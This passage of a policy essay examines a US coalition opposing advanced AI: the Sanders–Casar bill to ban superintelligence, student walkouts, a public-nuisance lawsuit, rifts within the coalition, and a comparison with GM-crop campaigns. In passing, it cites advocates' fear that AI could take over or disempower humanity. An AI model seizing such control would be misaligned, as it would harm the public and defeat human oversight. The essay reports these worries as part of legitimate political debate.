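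The article offers no evidence that the event weakened opposition to Trump. Democrats won both chambers of Congress seven weeks later, so any effect must have been small, but a one-day conference could hardly have changed the election much either way. Musk's donation is also weak evidence of what the institute wanted 11 years later.

The complaint about legitimacy is harder to answer. Blackburn has promised to deport immigrants "whether it takes planes, trains or starships". An immigrant who belongs to one of the unions on the platform might reasonably refuse to join an alliance with her, even if he was very worried about AI. Campaigners who invite both sides usually talk about the conservatives they hope to gain, but they also need to count the people on the left who will leave. Nobody seems to have measured either number.

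### What has the alliance achieved?

Eight days after the assembly, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

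The bill goes further than the principles in the institute's poll. One principle would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, whereas Sanders and Casar would ban it permanently. A conservative who signed the Declaration could oppose the bill without contradicting himself, and might also object to a new government department.

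Both sponsors are progressives. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that they wanted the bill to be a top priority for Democrats if the party won Congress, which it did. They must reintroduce it in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Whether any Republican who spoke at the assembly co-sponsors it will show how far the agreement extends beyond principles.

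The alliance has had more success in setting up organisations. According to the World Socialist Web Site, the assembly launched the walkout campaign and a coalition of more than 50 groups that would work on state laws from January. Humans First planned a 35-stop bus tour called "Data Center Revolt". The assembly thus led to a walkout with left-leaning partners and a tour by a conservative group, a split that someone who favours separate organisations would recommend.

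Other campaigners have gone to court. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* describes a suit in San Francisco by four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, which both signed the Declaration. The groups want a judge to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models. They argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, which legally means conduct that harms or endangers the public. A lawsuit doesn't need Republican votes, but a judge may hesitate to halt an industry largely because of disasters that haven't happened.

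The alliance has not changed Trump's mind. A week after the assembly, he told the United Nations that his government would "encourage" superintelligence and "not rein it in". House Speaker Mike Johnson also rejected a moratorium, saying that it would let China overtake the United States. Congress has made more progress on bills to protect households from the cost of data centres' electricity, but these would burden AI companies much less than a ban.

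### Do the strands want the same thing?

Participants in the October walkout had very different complaints. At Florida A&M University, students talked about surveillance and software that rejects job applicants. In Colorado, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, one organiser was concerned about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers, and another wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. All of them could support the slogan "Freeze AI", but it is less clear that they would accept the same law.

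The Pro-Human AI Coalition wants to build some AI itself. Its five areas of work include designing systems that are "safe, open, and fair" and creating demand for better AI products. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute and co-founded the coalition, told Scripps News that he wants developers to build useful tools instead of "scary rogue things". These aims wouldn't satisfy an illustrator who objects to all machine-made art.

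Some groups in the movement also disagree about the facts. Understanding AI notes that opponents of data centres complain most often about water, a worry that some AI-risk advocates consider greatly exaggerated. Many people on the left think companies are overstating how fast AI is improving, which makes it hard for them to share AI-risk advocates' fear that very fast progress might lead to AI taking over the world.

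They sometimes support rival candidates too. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina in March 2026, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against the incumbent, Valerie Foushee. A super PAC led by Brad Carson, who also leads Public First, backed Foushee, and she narrowly won. Sanders and Carson both want stricter rules on AI, but they also care about other things when choosing a candidate.

Concessions could split a coalition like this. Suppose a third of its members mainly want lower electricity bills, a third want safer chatbots for children and a third want to stop superintelligence. The AI companies could agree to pay for their own electricity and restrict children's accounts. If that satisfied the first two groups, the coalition would lose two-thirds of its members without the companies slowing AI development at all. Residents opposing a local data centre may leave even sooner, because a developer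 can satisfy them by moving the project. After one developer withdrew a data centre planned for Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar project about a hundred miles away.

The data-centre bill that Sanders introduced with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is meant to keep AI's opponents united. It would pause construction until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law, giving residents a reprieve and other opponents something to bargain with. But their incentives would still differ. Someone who just doesn't want a data centre nearby would be best off if Congress never passed the law, because the ban would then continue. Understanding AI expects the industry to keep growing because its opponents are too divided. That is also a prediction, and the opponents have only been working together for a few months.

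### A lesson from genetically modified crops

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops faced many of the same choices in the 1990s, and had much more success in Europe than in the United States. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Several governments had said in 1999 that they would block new approvals, and France and Italy had environment ministers from green parties at the time. In Britain the Labour government supported the technology, but protesters had help from the right-leaning *Daily Mail*, which attacked "Frankenstein food", and from supermarkets, which removed GM ingredients from their own brands.

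American campaigners against GM food had few powerful allies in either party. They won some local victories, including a 2014 Vermont law that required companies to label GM food. Two years later, Congress replaced it with a national rule that let companies put the information behind a code for shoppers to scan. Members of both parties voted for it, and President Obama signed it. Opponents of AI could lose their state laws in the same way if they have too few allies in Washington.

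Opponents of AI already have more political allies than opponents of GM crops did, including Sanders on the left and Hawley on the right. But they lack the European campaigners' advantage that shoppers could put pressure on supermarkets by refusing to buy GM food. A boycott of chatbots might reduce AI companies' income, but it wouldn't stop investors from funding more powerful systems. Europe could also keep GM crops out of its own fields while American farmers grew them, whereas a pause on superintelligence would protect nobody if another country built it anyway.
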